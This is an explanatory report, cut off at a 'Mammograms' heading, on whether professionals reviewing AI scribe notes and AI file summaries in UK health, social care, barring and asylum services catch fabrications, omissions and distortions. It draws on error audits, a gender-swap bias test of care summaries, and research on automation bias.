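# Human Checking of AI-Written Notes and Summaries in Public Services: Do Reviewers Catch the Errors?

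## How AI drafts become official records, and what the reviewer is asked to do

Public services depend on written records, such as consultation notes, home visit assessments and case file summaries, and software now writes the first draft of many of them. An AI scribe, which health services often call an ambient scribe or ambient voice technology, records and transcribes a conversation, then drafts a note from it. An AI summariser condenses existing documents, such as a case file, into a shorter text. Both use large language models, programs that generate text after training on very large amounts of writing, and both make mistakes. The usual safeguard is for a professional, the reviewer, to check the draft before it enters the official record.

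A draft is accurate if it reflects its source, which may be the conversation, its recording or transcript, or the documents. A fabrication, often called a "hallucination", is content with no basis in the source. An omission is a relevant fact in the source that the draft leaves out. A distortion is content from the source with its meaning, emphasis, certainty or speaker changed.

Mistakes of this kind matter because other people later act on the record. In *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, Karl Hopkins, a UK public sector practitioner, writes that the next serious AI failure in government may be a helpful summary that someone accepted under pressure and filed. He argues that most oversight of public sector AI begins with whether a system influenced a decision, and by then the text everyone reasons from is already in the file.

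### From a conversation to a signed note

Suppose a woman tells her GP that she has stopped taking her evening tablet because it made her dizzy, and mentions that her diabetic sister drove her to the surgery. In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) studied a 2025 pilot of AI scribes in GP surgeries and hospital clinics across two counties in the English Midlands. They interviewed 45 people and sat in on 16 hours of consultations. Their account shows what would happen to this woman's words.

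The GP asks for the patient's consent and starts the recording on a desktop computer or a phone, then mostly stops typing and talks to her. Speech recognition software turns the sound into text, and another component separates the speakers. An error at this stage could turn "stopped" into "swapped". Anything that nobody says aloud is missing from the transcript. If the GP sees that the patient is unsteady on her feet but doesn't mention it, the scribe has no record of it. Clinicians in the pilot adapted by narrating what they were doing. One GP spoke as if there were "a ghost in the room" and felt more robotic as a result.

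The transcript then goes to a language model with written instructions (the prompt) and a template that sets the headings and style of the document, whether that is a consultation note, a referral letter or a plain-language letter for the patient. The model generates new sentences, so the document can differ from the transcript in what it includes, its order and its wording. At this step, the model could wrongly record the sister's diabetes as the patient's. Clinicians do not always control the template. One manager told the researchers that clinicians kept wanting to tweak their prompts, but the organisation refused because it had not approved the result.

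When the consultation ends, the GP stops the recording, reads and corrects the draft and, if the scribe is a stand-alone product, copies the text into the patient's record by hand. Many of the clinicians whom Cresswell and colleagues interviewed also spent substantial time cutting extraneous detail, restructuring, and adding what the draft lacked, such as drug doses, relevant history, or prescription numbers that nobody had read out. Medical secretaries did some of this work too, usually without having heard the conversation. Because the same person finishes and checks the note in one sitting, a count of edits isn't an easy way to measure checking, since a GP may change twenty words for style and miss a wrong dose.

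At sign-off, the reviewer accepts the draft as the official record. An employer may also ask for an attestation, a recorded statement, usually a tick or a click, that the reviewer checked the draft. Once signed off, the note has the same standing as one the GP typed. It doesn't show which sentences the GP considered and which the GP never read. Anyone else would need an audit trail (the stored recording, transcript, drafts, edits and sign-off) to work that out.

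Later readers, such as the next GP, a hospital consultant or perhaps a court, have to rely on the note because they did not hear the conversation. One GP in the pilot complained of needing five minutes to read what had happened last time, compared with 20 seconds for the GP's own brief notes. A few clinicians also found that the generated summaries, unlike their own, did not remind them of the consultation. One hospital clinician described dictating a letter as a way of remembering the case and thinking it through. If accepting a draft helps less with this, even the person who signed the note may, some months later, rely on it almost as much as someone who was not there.

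### How widely public services use these tools

Social work has taken up scribes quickly. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) cites an estimate that around a third of UK social workers use generative AI tools that can transcribe. Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose study of social workers is the main British evidence on how they use scribes. The institute counted 85 local authorities with AI transcription in social care, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That may be too low, since Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice* (2026) ties the figure of 85 to a single product in the previous year. Much of this use is in English councils. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers et al., 2026) describes dozens of English authorities piloting tools that sort the content of assessment meetings into standard templates.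 In Scotland, the head of social work at Dumfries and Galloway Council spoke about frontline use at a CELCIS webinar in February 2026.

CARE reports that 98% of GPs have access to AI transcription through Accurx, a digital healthcare platform, but this figure doesn't measure how many consultations end in an AI draft. Official counts can also understate use. Before the Midlands pilot, many clinicians were already using scribes informally and pasting the output into patient records, and Parker reports that NHS England had to tell providers to stop using products that failed its data protection and safety standards.

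In the justice system, the Ministry of Justice is piloting transcription for probation officers, who supervise people serving sentences in the community. Its early results show a 75% cut in note-taking time. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), a six-month investigation by a campaign group, found that the Home Office uses a case summarisation tool in every asylum decision. Similar tools for the police are still at the planning stage. Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* (July 2026) announced pilots of automatic summaries of digital evidence, with the aim of extending them to all forces in 2027.

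### Checking against memory and checking against a file

The GP in the example has a great advantage as a reviewer because they were at the appointment. The woman said she had stopped the tablet, the draft lists her as still taking it, and the GP can spot the mismatch without looking anything up. That advantage fades as time passes and the reviewer sees other people. The Ministry of Justice quotes a probation officer who had ten appointments in a single day and for the first time finished every note before going home. An officer who left all ten drafts until the evening would have to remember each conversation apart from the other nine. Where the service keeps a recording, it could settle a doubt, but only if the reviewer suspects an error and has time to listen.

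Professionals also differ in how much of the work they give to the tool. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation that summarised the Ada Lovelace Institute's study, some social workers let the tool record and summarise, others use it to record but write the report themselves, and others only dictate. Social workers who dictate decide what the record should contain before any draft exists, while those who receive a finished summary have to judge what the tool selected from memory alone.

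Someone reviewing a file summary may have no memory of the events to check it against. The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), for example, decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Employers in those fields have a legal duty to refer people who have caused harm or pose a risk of it, and anyone on one of the Barred Lists commits an offence by seeking such work. DBS's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) puts the number of people on the lists at almost 110,000, with 6,431 added in the year to March 2026. It also includes a "referral summarisation tool" among the AI trials then under way.

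In October 2026 DBS published an entry for that tool in the government's register of algorithms, and Illingworth (2026) quotes the entry at length in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*. The tool covers referrals that arrive through the online portal, which make up more than 80% of all referrals by DBS's figures. One model captions the images in the file, a second supports a search through the documents, and a third writes the text from the passages the search returns. The result is a PDF of key information that cites the source document for each point. The PDF is attached automatically when a caseworker first opens the case, before they have read any of the documents.

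This happens at triage, the first look at a case. DBS says its triage caseworkers "still review the evidence and make all decisions as before". About 16 of them share some 1,200 cases a month, which Illingworth works out at 75 each, or three or four a day. That leaves roughly two hours per case for someone who does nothing else. A caseworker could properly read a file of 60 pages in that time, the limit DBS set for the redacted cases in its testing. A much longer file, or several in a row, would be harder to read properly at that pace.

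DBS itself identified over-reliance on the summaries as a risk. It responded with training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality assurance, but Illingworth objects that most of this amounts to telling people to rely on the tool less. He worries more about omissions. The automated checks compare the summary with the passages the search returned, so if the search missed a page, the summary can still be faithful to those passages and cite the right documents. A caseworker who follows the citations can confirm what the summary contains, but would have to read the file to find what it left out. The worst result would be a case closing at triage because the summary gave no one a reason to send it on.

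This seems right about the mechanism. Illingworth goes further and treats the tool as a decision that the pages do not deserve a person's time, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that caseworkers must review them. Only evidence can show whether caseworkers review the pages as thoroughly as before when a summary is already open. DBS tested the tool on about 140 real cases but has published no accuracy figure. Yet DBS's own advice to employers, *How to make a good quality barring referral*, asks for witness statements as first-hand accounts, "not summary".

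The two reviewing tasks are best distinguished by what the reviewer already knows about the source, not by the type of software, because that knowledge determines how hard the review is. Ofsted, the inspectorate for schools and children's services in England, has a tool that suggests wording for three sections of a children's home inspection report from the written evidence of the inspection. According to Ofsted's *AI Writing Assistant (Social Care)*, inspectors then edit, review and quality-assure the text. Like the DBS tool, Ofsted's tool works from documents, but an inspector who gathered the evidence knows what should be in the report and may well notice if a finding is missing. A medical secretary tidying the note of a consultation she did not attend lacks that knowledge, so her task is closer to the DBS caseworker's than to the GP's.

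### The argument behind the safeguard

When a public body answers concerns about AI drafts by pointing to human review, it relies on an argument with several steps, few of which it usually spells out. The conclusion is that errors in the drafts will seldom survive into the official record, and that the body will find out if they do. For that to follow, all of these have to hold:

1. The reviewer can recognise the error. Something within reach must conflict with the draft: a memory, a recording, a page of the file, or plain common sense. Evidence against this would be errors that read smoothly and that a competent professional could not identify without a source they lack or have no time to open.

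2. The reviewer reads the draft. Sign-offs seconds after a long document opens would count against this, as would staff who tell researchers that they skim on busy days. Reading the draft is also less than checking it, since a person can read every word of a summary and never open the file.

3. The reviewer notices the error. The telling evidence comes from planted errors, which researchers or employers put into drafts on purpose so that they can count how many reviewers catch. If attentive professionals with the source available still pass many of them, this step fails. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output in place of one's own checking, gives a reason to expect that some will.

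4. The reviewer corrects the error. People may notice a fault and let it stand because it looks minor or because fixing it is a nuisance. The second reason is not far-fetched: users in the Midlands pilot found notes difficult to reconfigure substantially inside the scribe. A correction can also stop short, for instance if the GP mends the note while a letter from the same transcript goes out with the mistake in it.

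5. Someone can tell afterwards if this failed. Deleted recordings and overwritten first drafts would count against this, and so would spot checks too thin to find anything. Open Rights Group reports that Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the asylum summaries generated between April and July. Even a good quality measure can look in the wrong place. DBS scores 99.94% on its measure of correctly closed barring cases, but a closure counts as wrong only if somebody later deems it so, and a case that ended at triage for want of a missing page may never come back to anyone's desk.

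Studies of these steps use two main measures. Coverage is the share of drafts that reviewers check in full against their memory or the source. The detection rate is the share of errors in the drafts examined that reviewers notice. Studies often report only one of the two. For example, an experiment that asks doctors to review a draft can measure the detection rate, but not how often they would check drafts in full in their normal work. A low detection rate does not prove that reviewers were careless, because they may have had no means of recognising some of the errors they missed.

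If errors are spread evenly across drafts and reviewers notice none in the drafts they skim, the share of errors they catch is the share of drafts they check in full multiplied by the share of errors they notice in those drafts. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 200 errors, and reviewers check 60% of the drafts in full and notice half the errors in those. They catch 60 errors, and the other 140 go into the record even if they correct everything they notice. If a manager then made them check every draft in full and they still noticed only half the errors, 100 would go into the record.

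## What kinds of error the drafts contain, and which a reviewer could see

Whether a reviewer can recognise an error depends partly on whether it is a fabrication, an omission or a distortion, and recent tests of AI scribes found all three. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes notes with a fabricated finding, "no masses found", when nobody in the recorded consultation had mentioned masses. In a consultation described in *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note omitted the diagnosis and kept the advice. In another, the note distorted the plan by recording an ECG (a heart tracing) as done that day, when the patient still had to arrange it with reception.

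### What it takes to see an error

A reviewer can spot some errors from the text alone. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* quotes a transcript in which "the upper left K9 is measly angulated", and anyone who reads that will suspect that the software misheard. But when the software turned "upper right canine" into "upper left canine", the sentence still made sense, so a reviewer would need to remember the patient's mouth, or look at it again, to catch the error.

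A reviewer who remembers the meeting can catch many errors that read well. One scribe tested by Fox and colleagues replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that was never mentioned. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. A GP who was in the room would probably notice both errors. Figures are harder to remember. One patient recalled an HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, of about 7.7%, but the note recorded 7.0%. By the end of a clinic, the GP might well need the recording to catch that error.

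The clinician's memory is sometimes a better check than the recording. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible on the recording, and the note listed a definite allergy to aspirin. That entry could lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. A medical secretary who played the recording back would learn only that the answer was unclear, but the clinician who heard the answer could correct the note. Sometimes neither the recording nor the clinician's memory helps. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers scripted mistakes into an interpreter's lines, and more than half of them appeared in the notes of two vendors' scribes. A clinician who speaks no Spanish remembers the interpreter's version, which matches the draft.

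Someone reviewing a summary of a file may have only the file to check it against. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated GP records, includes an AI summary that gave worsening diabetes as the reason for a higher dose of metformin. According to the full record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and the blood test had not yet happened. Worsening diabetes is such a common reason to raise the dose that few readers would open the file to check it.

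Omissions are hard to catch whatever material the reviewer has, because there is no sentence to question and the reviewer has to supply their own idea of what the note should contain. Maxim Topaz, who researches nursing and data science at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still reads coherently. That is an expert's judgement and not a measurement, but it fits the lack of a sentence to question. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that automated checkers have the same weakness. A slant in what a tool emphasises can be even harder to see, because it may show only when someone compares many records.

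### A census of three scribes

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published an unusually detailed count of errors in notes written by three commercial scribes, which they do not name. They put the same 142 consultations through the scribes and collected 565 notes. None of the consultations involved real patients. Clinicians and actors recorded 57 as mock UK GP appointments, 45 were simulated American ones, and the team wrote the other 40. A language model, Claude Opus 5, checked every note 12 times, looking for a particular kind of mistake on each of the first 11 passes. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and a second model, GPT-5.5, then tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled disagreements.

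After this, 618 findings remained, in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). Many findings duplicate others, and the team's best estimate is about 265 distinct errors. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, so some invented a name, a sex or a date that a record might have supplied. Excluding those classes of error, 24.8% of notes had an error. The share of notes with an error ranged from 21.3% to 42.3% across scribes, but the scribes received the consultations in different ways, and the team warns against ranking them. The share was highest for notes from the mock UK GP appointments, at 43.4%.

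The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation, the clinician prescribed up to two 500mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded half that dose. The next largest group concerned identity. One patient gave his name as John Smith, but the note described a 32-year-old woman.

The most striking errors came from ten telephone consultations, for which two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations. In one, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note had a physical examination section describing the rash. The clinician who took the call could recognise this error if they read that section. A hospital doctor reading the note a month later would reasonably assume that someone had looked at the rash.

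The authors work for Composo, a firm that sells tools for evaluating AI output, so they have a commercial interest in finding that scribes need evaluating. They published their prompts and all 618 findings, which lets others check the method, although the scribes' terms of service kept them from releasing the notes. They also asked two doctors to judge samples of candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had accepted. One of the authors upheld 20 of 21 accepted findings, and a clinician from outside the study upheld 12 of 12. But the doctors also judged all 13 rejected candidates in the samples to be genuine errors. Either the models had rejected real errors, or doctors tend to agree when they are shown a flagged error.

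### Why the share runs from 28% to 97%

To find out how much the result depended on strictness, the team had 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, reviewed again. The instruction in the main count was to reject a candidate for any defensible reason. The new instruction was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if minor or arguable.

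| Reviewing model | Instruction | Candidate errors kept | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle splits | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | Keep if a reviewer would want it corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The top and bottom rows have the same model, notes and transcripts, so the instruction alone raised the share of notes with an error from 28% to 97%. For example, the strict review kept 4.3% of the candidate errors that involved text under the wrong heading, because the fact is still somewhere in the note and that counts as a defence. The lenient review kept 88.5% of them, because most doctors would want to move the text.

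The strict count is closer to the number of notes with an error that is hard to excuse. Most of the errors it kept were serious, with 476 graded by the team as likely to affect treatment or safety. The lenient count is closer to what a reviewer has to fix at sign-off. Neither is the true error rate, so a buyer learns very little from hearing that a scribe has errors in 5% of its notes without knowing what the vendor counted.

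Under the strict standard, the models upheld 24.6% of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. Omissions are harder to confirm because they depend on what the note should have contained, whereas a fabricated fact can easily be checked against the transcript. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the models had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, though perhaps not where a doctor would look for it. The strict standard probably explains much of the difference between the census, where omissions make up 23% of the errors, and several earlier audits by human reviewers, where they make up between 54% and 86%.

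### What doctors and auditors counted

Doctors using a scribe with their own patients found fewer problems. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California who rated 356 draft notes from their own clinics in July and August 2024. They found nothing wrong with about two-thirds of the notes. They reported that 18% had omissions, 11.5% had fabrications, and 9.3% had real remarks from the visit that the scribe had wrongly included or misattributed. In 19 notes (5.3%), they found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain when that was not the plan.

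The omission figure is close to that of the census, which found omissions in 15.4% of notes, but the two methods miss different errors. The physicians rated notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so their count leaves out any detail that the scribe omitted and the physician had forgotten. They were also volunteers, and they rated fewer notes than Taylor and colleagues had asked for.

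Ontario's purchasing agency tested AI scribes before approving them for doctors to buy. It gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario reviewed the assessors' comments and found inaccuracies in the notes from all 20 approved vendors. Nine vendors' scribes fabricated content, including referrals for therapy that nobody in the recording had proposed. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details of a patient's mental health in at least one test, including six that did so in both.

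The test used only two recordings, so one unclear drug name could account for all twelve wrong drugs, and these counts can't be used to estimate an error rate for ordinary consultations. But the conditions favoured the vendors. They produced the notes offline and could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result, although they signed a statement that the notes were unedited. Accuracy carried 4% of the marks and had no minimum, so a vendor could score zero on it and still win approval. That left doctors to find the errors, and the Auditor General recommended that AI scribes require doctors to confirm they have reviewed the notes.

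Clinicians report similar errors in everyday use. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed feedback from a large American hospital system. The largest group of safety comments, 18.5%, was about wrong drug names, doses and instructions, and another 9.5% were about remarks or histories attached to the wrong person. But clinicians had commented on fewer than 1% of some 50,000 appointments, and 415 of the 470 physicians never commented. The comments therefore confirm that these errors occur with real patients, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

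### How human notes compare

These counts don't show whether a scribe's note is worse than one a busy doctor would have typed, but researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, which treats US military veterans, compared AI scribes' notes directly with clinicians'. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), they gave recordings of five staged appointments to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters then scored the notes for quality without knowing who had written them, and the clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest in a case of back pain, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes 20.3, according to HealthDay's *ACP Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026).

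The scribes fell furthest behind the clinicians on thoroughness, and they did particularly badly with background noise or a speaker in a mask. However, the clinicians had an easier task than usual because they were not writing their notes in a working clinic. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compares 18 AI notes from an outpatient service with the notes its own clinicians made of the same appointments. There the AI notes scored higher, with 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6. They were more thorough and better organised, but slightly less accurate. Eighteen pairs are too few to settle the matter, but a reviewer would find it hard to spot a mistake in a well-organised note.

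Human records can also be far from what happened, and can include examinations that were never done. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had observers shadow nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 appointments. The doctors were told that the study was about how they spent their time. Excluding entries that could not be verified by watching, observers could confirm only 53.2% of the body systems that the notes recorded as examined. The unsupported entries mostly had little relevance to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, 27 of 33 recorded ear, nose and throat examinations lacked support, compared with 3 of 55 abdominal or genital ones. Berdahl and colleagues point to text that the records software fills in automatically as a likely cause.

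Omissions are common in human notes as well. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared notes on veterans with recordings of 49 visits, and found that most notes left out something the doctor and patient had discussed. AI and human file summaries seem fairly even in quality. In the study of simulated GP records, raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians' summaries, and they preferred the AI version in 25 of 70 cases. Omission also seems to be the main weakness of file summaries. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model since superseded, in which 2 of 100 clinical summaries contained a fabrication and 25 an omission.

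Even if doctors and AI scribes made the same number of errors, more of the AI's errors could go unnoticed. A doctor who records an examination they skipped is in a position to know that the entry is wrong, but a doctor who signs an AI scribe's note may not know that it contains such an entry.

### When each summary passes and the set is skewed

Taylor and colleagues also asked their physicians whether each note included or left out anything that might lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group. The physicians flagged 4 of 356 notes. This is weak evidence that the scribe was unbiased, because a physician reading one note cannot see how the scribe would have written about a different patient who said the same things.

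*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025, London School of Economics) made that comparison with English care records. The study began with social workers' descriptions of the needs of 617 older people in one London borough. Rickman used a language model to write a second version of each description with the person's gender reversed, so Mrs Smith became Mr Smith and everything else stayed the same. Rickman excluded descriptions that would not make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths. The test is based on counterfactual fairness, the idea that a model treats a person fairly if its output would have been the same had only their gender been different.

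Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, passed on every measure, but Google's Gemma, from the same year, did not. Gemma's summaries used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. Gemma described one man as having a "complex medical history", no care package and poor mobility, but described an otherwise identical woman as managing her personal care despite her limitations. In another pair, the man's summary recorded that he had gone into hospital after a fall and received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The woman's summary referred to these illnesses as "subsequent health complications".

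The social worker who receives that last summary would read that Mrs Smith had a fall and health complications, which is true. A summary has to leave things out, and "health complications" is a fair description of three illnesses if space is short. A very careful reviewer with the file open might put the delirium back, but they would have no reason to think that the tool used the vaguer phrase because the patient was a woman, since there is no summary of Mr Smith to compare it with. A colleague reviewing a real man's summary would see a full list of illnesses and find nothing wrong with that either.

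The average difference per summary was also very small. Gemma used 15,065 words about physical health for men and 14,391 for women, across 3,702 summaries of each gender. That is roughly one extra word for every five or six summaries. Some pairs differed far more than others, but no reviewer working through a normal caseload could detect an average difference of that size. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms across all the summaries and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a term that was missing from the original, so the skew came mainly from what Gemma left out about women rather than from fabrications that someone could trace.

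Rickman did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's care. Councils allocate care according to need, so a manager who uses the summaries to decide which of two people to see first may choose the one whose needs sound greater. Meeting the person should correct some of that impression, though Rickman doubts it would correct all of it.

The original descriptions were at most 500 words long and both models are now old, so the result is not direct evidence about the tools that councils use today. A commentary on the study, *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, concludes that choosing a model is a clinical decision. It would be a mistake to base that choice on this one test, because other research, which Rickman cites, found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content. A council would have to run the swap on its own kind of records. Comparing its existing summaries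 of men and women would not be enough, because the men and women it supports may have different needs.

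## Why people miss errors in automated work

A GP who heard the patient say "ibuprofen" can recognise that "nifedipine" in the draft is wrong, but may still sign the note. Psychologists studied similar lapses in cockpits long before AI scribes existed. They attribute many of them to automation bias, which Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described in 1996 as using automated cues as a mental shortcut.

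Relying on an automated tool is often reasonable. If the tool is right 98 times in 100, a person who accepts everything it produces will also be right 98 times in 100, with almost no effort. In the other two cases, the person accepts an error, either because they didn't look for it or because they looked and believed the tool anyway.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong output, as when a GP signs off a note that records an invented examination. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a GP fails to add a diagnosis that the draft left out. Both terms describe what the person does, whereas an omission in a draft is a gap in the text.

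PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a mix-up between Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, and diltiazem, a heart drug. A pharmacy staff member accepted diltiazem as the correct drug in the ordering system. The nurse then noticed that the drug cabinet's display disagreed with a handwritten entry on the patient's chart, but trusted the display. Closer reading would not have helped, because the nurse had already seen the discrepancy.

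### Four other reasons to miss the same error

Suppose a GP signs 20 notes after a long clinic and misses a wrong dose in the eighteenth. Automation bias could be the cause, but an observer couldn't distinguish it from four other causes. The GP may have stopped checking because the AI scribe had always been right, which researchers call complacency. The first number the GP saw may have swayed their judgement, as it would have in a colleague's draft (anchoring). The GP may have become less vigilant by the eighteenth note. Or errors may be so rare that the GP overlooked this one, as people tend to do when searching for anything rare.

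| Cause | Change that should help the GP catch the dose | Change that should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Telling the GP that a trainee wrote the draft | Putting the line of transcript with the right dose beside the draft |
| Complacency | Putting the line of transcript with the right dose beside the draft | Moving the note to the start of the session |
| Anchoring | Having the GP write down the dose before seeing the draft | Telling the GP that a trainee wrote the draft |
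| Decline in vigilance | Moving the note to the start of the session | Telling the GP that a trainee wrote the draft |
| Rarity of errors | Putting errors into half of the notes | Moving the note to the start of the session |

For any two of these causes, at least one change should help with one but not the other. Complacency and rarity are the hardest to separate, because a reliable tool seldom makes errors. Telling the GP that a trainee wrote the draft should make a complacent GP start checking again, but it wouldn't make errors any less rare.

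Outside an experiment, several of these causes can operate at once. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes complacency as most likely when a system has generally been reliable, the user has several tasks, and the shift is nearly over. It treats complacency as related to automation bias but distinct. In a 2010 synthesis, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. People with competing tasks, they argued, turn their attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. They found both problems in experts as well as novices.

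Attention here includes taking in the information a person looks at. In some experiments, people opened all the information they needed to see that the automated advice was wrong and followed it anyway. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, describe this as looking without seeing. A log showing that a reviewer opened the transcript would therefore rule out the simplest form of complacency, but would not show that the reviewer took in its contents.

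### The flight simulator

The classic experiment is in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, the students used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

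The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events (2.44 of six on average), compared with 3% (0.18 of six) for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time (3.92 of six on average), although the gauges or map in front of them contradicted it. Almost a quarter followed all six.

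Students without the aid worked for just as long and faced the same events, so neither fading vigilance nor the rarity of the events can explain the gap between the 3% and 41% miss rates. The 65% figure has no such comparison, because students without the aid had no instructions to follow.

The students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet many still relied on it when it failed. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, and those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the task made more. These are correlations among 39 people, so they can't show whether the beliefs or the errors came first.

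The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the aid would have had to fail on roughly one event in five before it stopped increasing the number of correct responses. A tool can therefore cause automation bias and still reduce the total number of errors.

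Professional pilots also followed false prompts. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alert system reported an engine fire that no other indicator confirmed. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. They described good practice correctly but had not followed it, which is a reason to be wary of reviewers' accounts of how they check.

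Skitka gave Aviation Today several explanations. People prefer the path of least effort. They also work less hard when they share a task, just as people clap less loudly in a crowd than alone, and sharing a task with a computer can have the same effect. Finally, they tend to defer to a computer as an authority that knows more than they do. This last explanation seems especially plausible for a junior professional. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) compares overruling an AI system with overruling a senior colleague who has given advice over the phone.

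### Prescriptions

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies, with a focus on healthcare. According to Ethical Psychology's (2026) summary, the review found that wrong advice from decision support raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This estimate comes from only four studies. The increase is relative, so if clinicians working alone got 20 cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

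Anchoring on a first draft can't be the whole explanation for missed errors. PSQH cites the review as finding that clinicians dropped their own correct decision in favour of wrong advice 6% to 11% of the time. These clinicians had decided before they saw the advice, so they could not have anchored on it. But most of the time they kept their correct answer, which suggests that reaching an answer first does protect people from wrong advice.

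The task in an experiment by Lyell and colleagues is closer to checking a note. They gave 120 Australian medical students, all in the last two years of their degree, nine scenarios, each with a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient. The prescribing software gave no alerts in three scenarios, flagged the dangerous medicine in another three, and in the last three missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. Students could use a standard drug reference throughout, and the researchers told them to check the alerts against it.

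Students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of scenarios when they had no alerts, 8.3% when the alerts were correct, and 77.8% when the alerts were wrong. Students also followed false alerts and withheld the safe medicine 64.3% of the time, compared with 7.4% without an alert.

Students who had no alerts to rely on still missed 49.1% of the dangerous medicines, presumably because they did not know the drugs well enough or did not look them up. With the software switched on but failing, the figure was 77.8%, so the failed software added 28.7 percentage points. Counting only the misses with the software switched on would have made automation bias seem responsible for all of them.

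Part of that difference may have another cause, because whenever the software missed a dangerous medicine, it raised a false alert about another medicine in the same scenario. Students may have spent their effort on the false alert, or felt they had already found the problem. The study design cannot separate the effect of this distraction from the effect of trusting the software when it gave no alert.

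Lyell and colleagues expected longer lists and interruptions to make students miss more errors, but neither did. Even with no alerts, students missed about as many errors in the long scenarios as in the short ones, so the long ones may not have been much harder. In further research, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people with decision support spent less time viewing the information they could check it against. When the support was wrong, less checking was associated with more prescribing errors.

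### Mammograms

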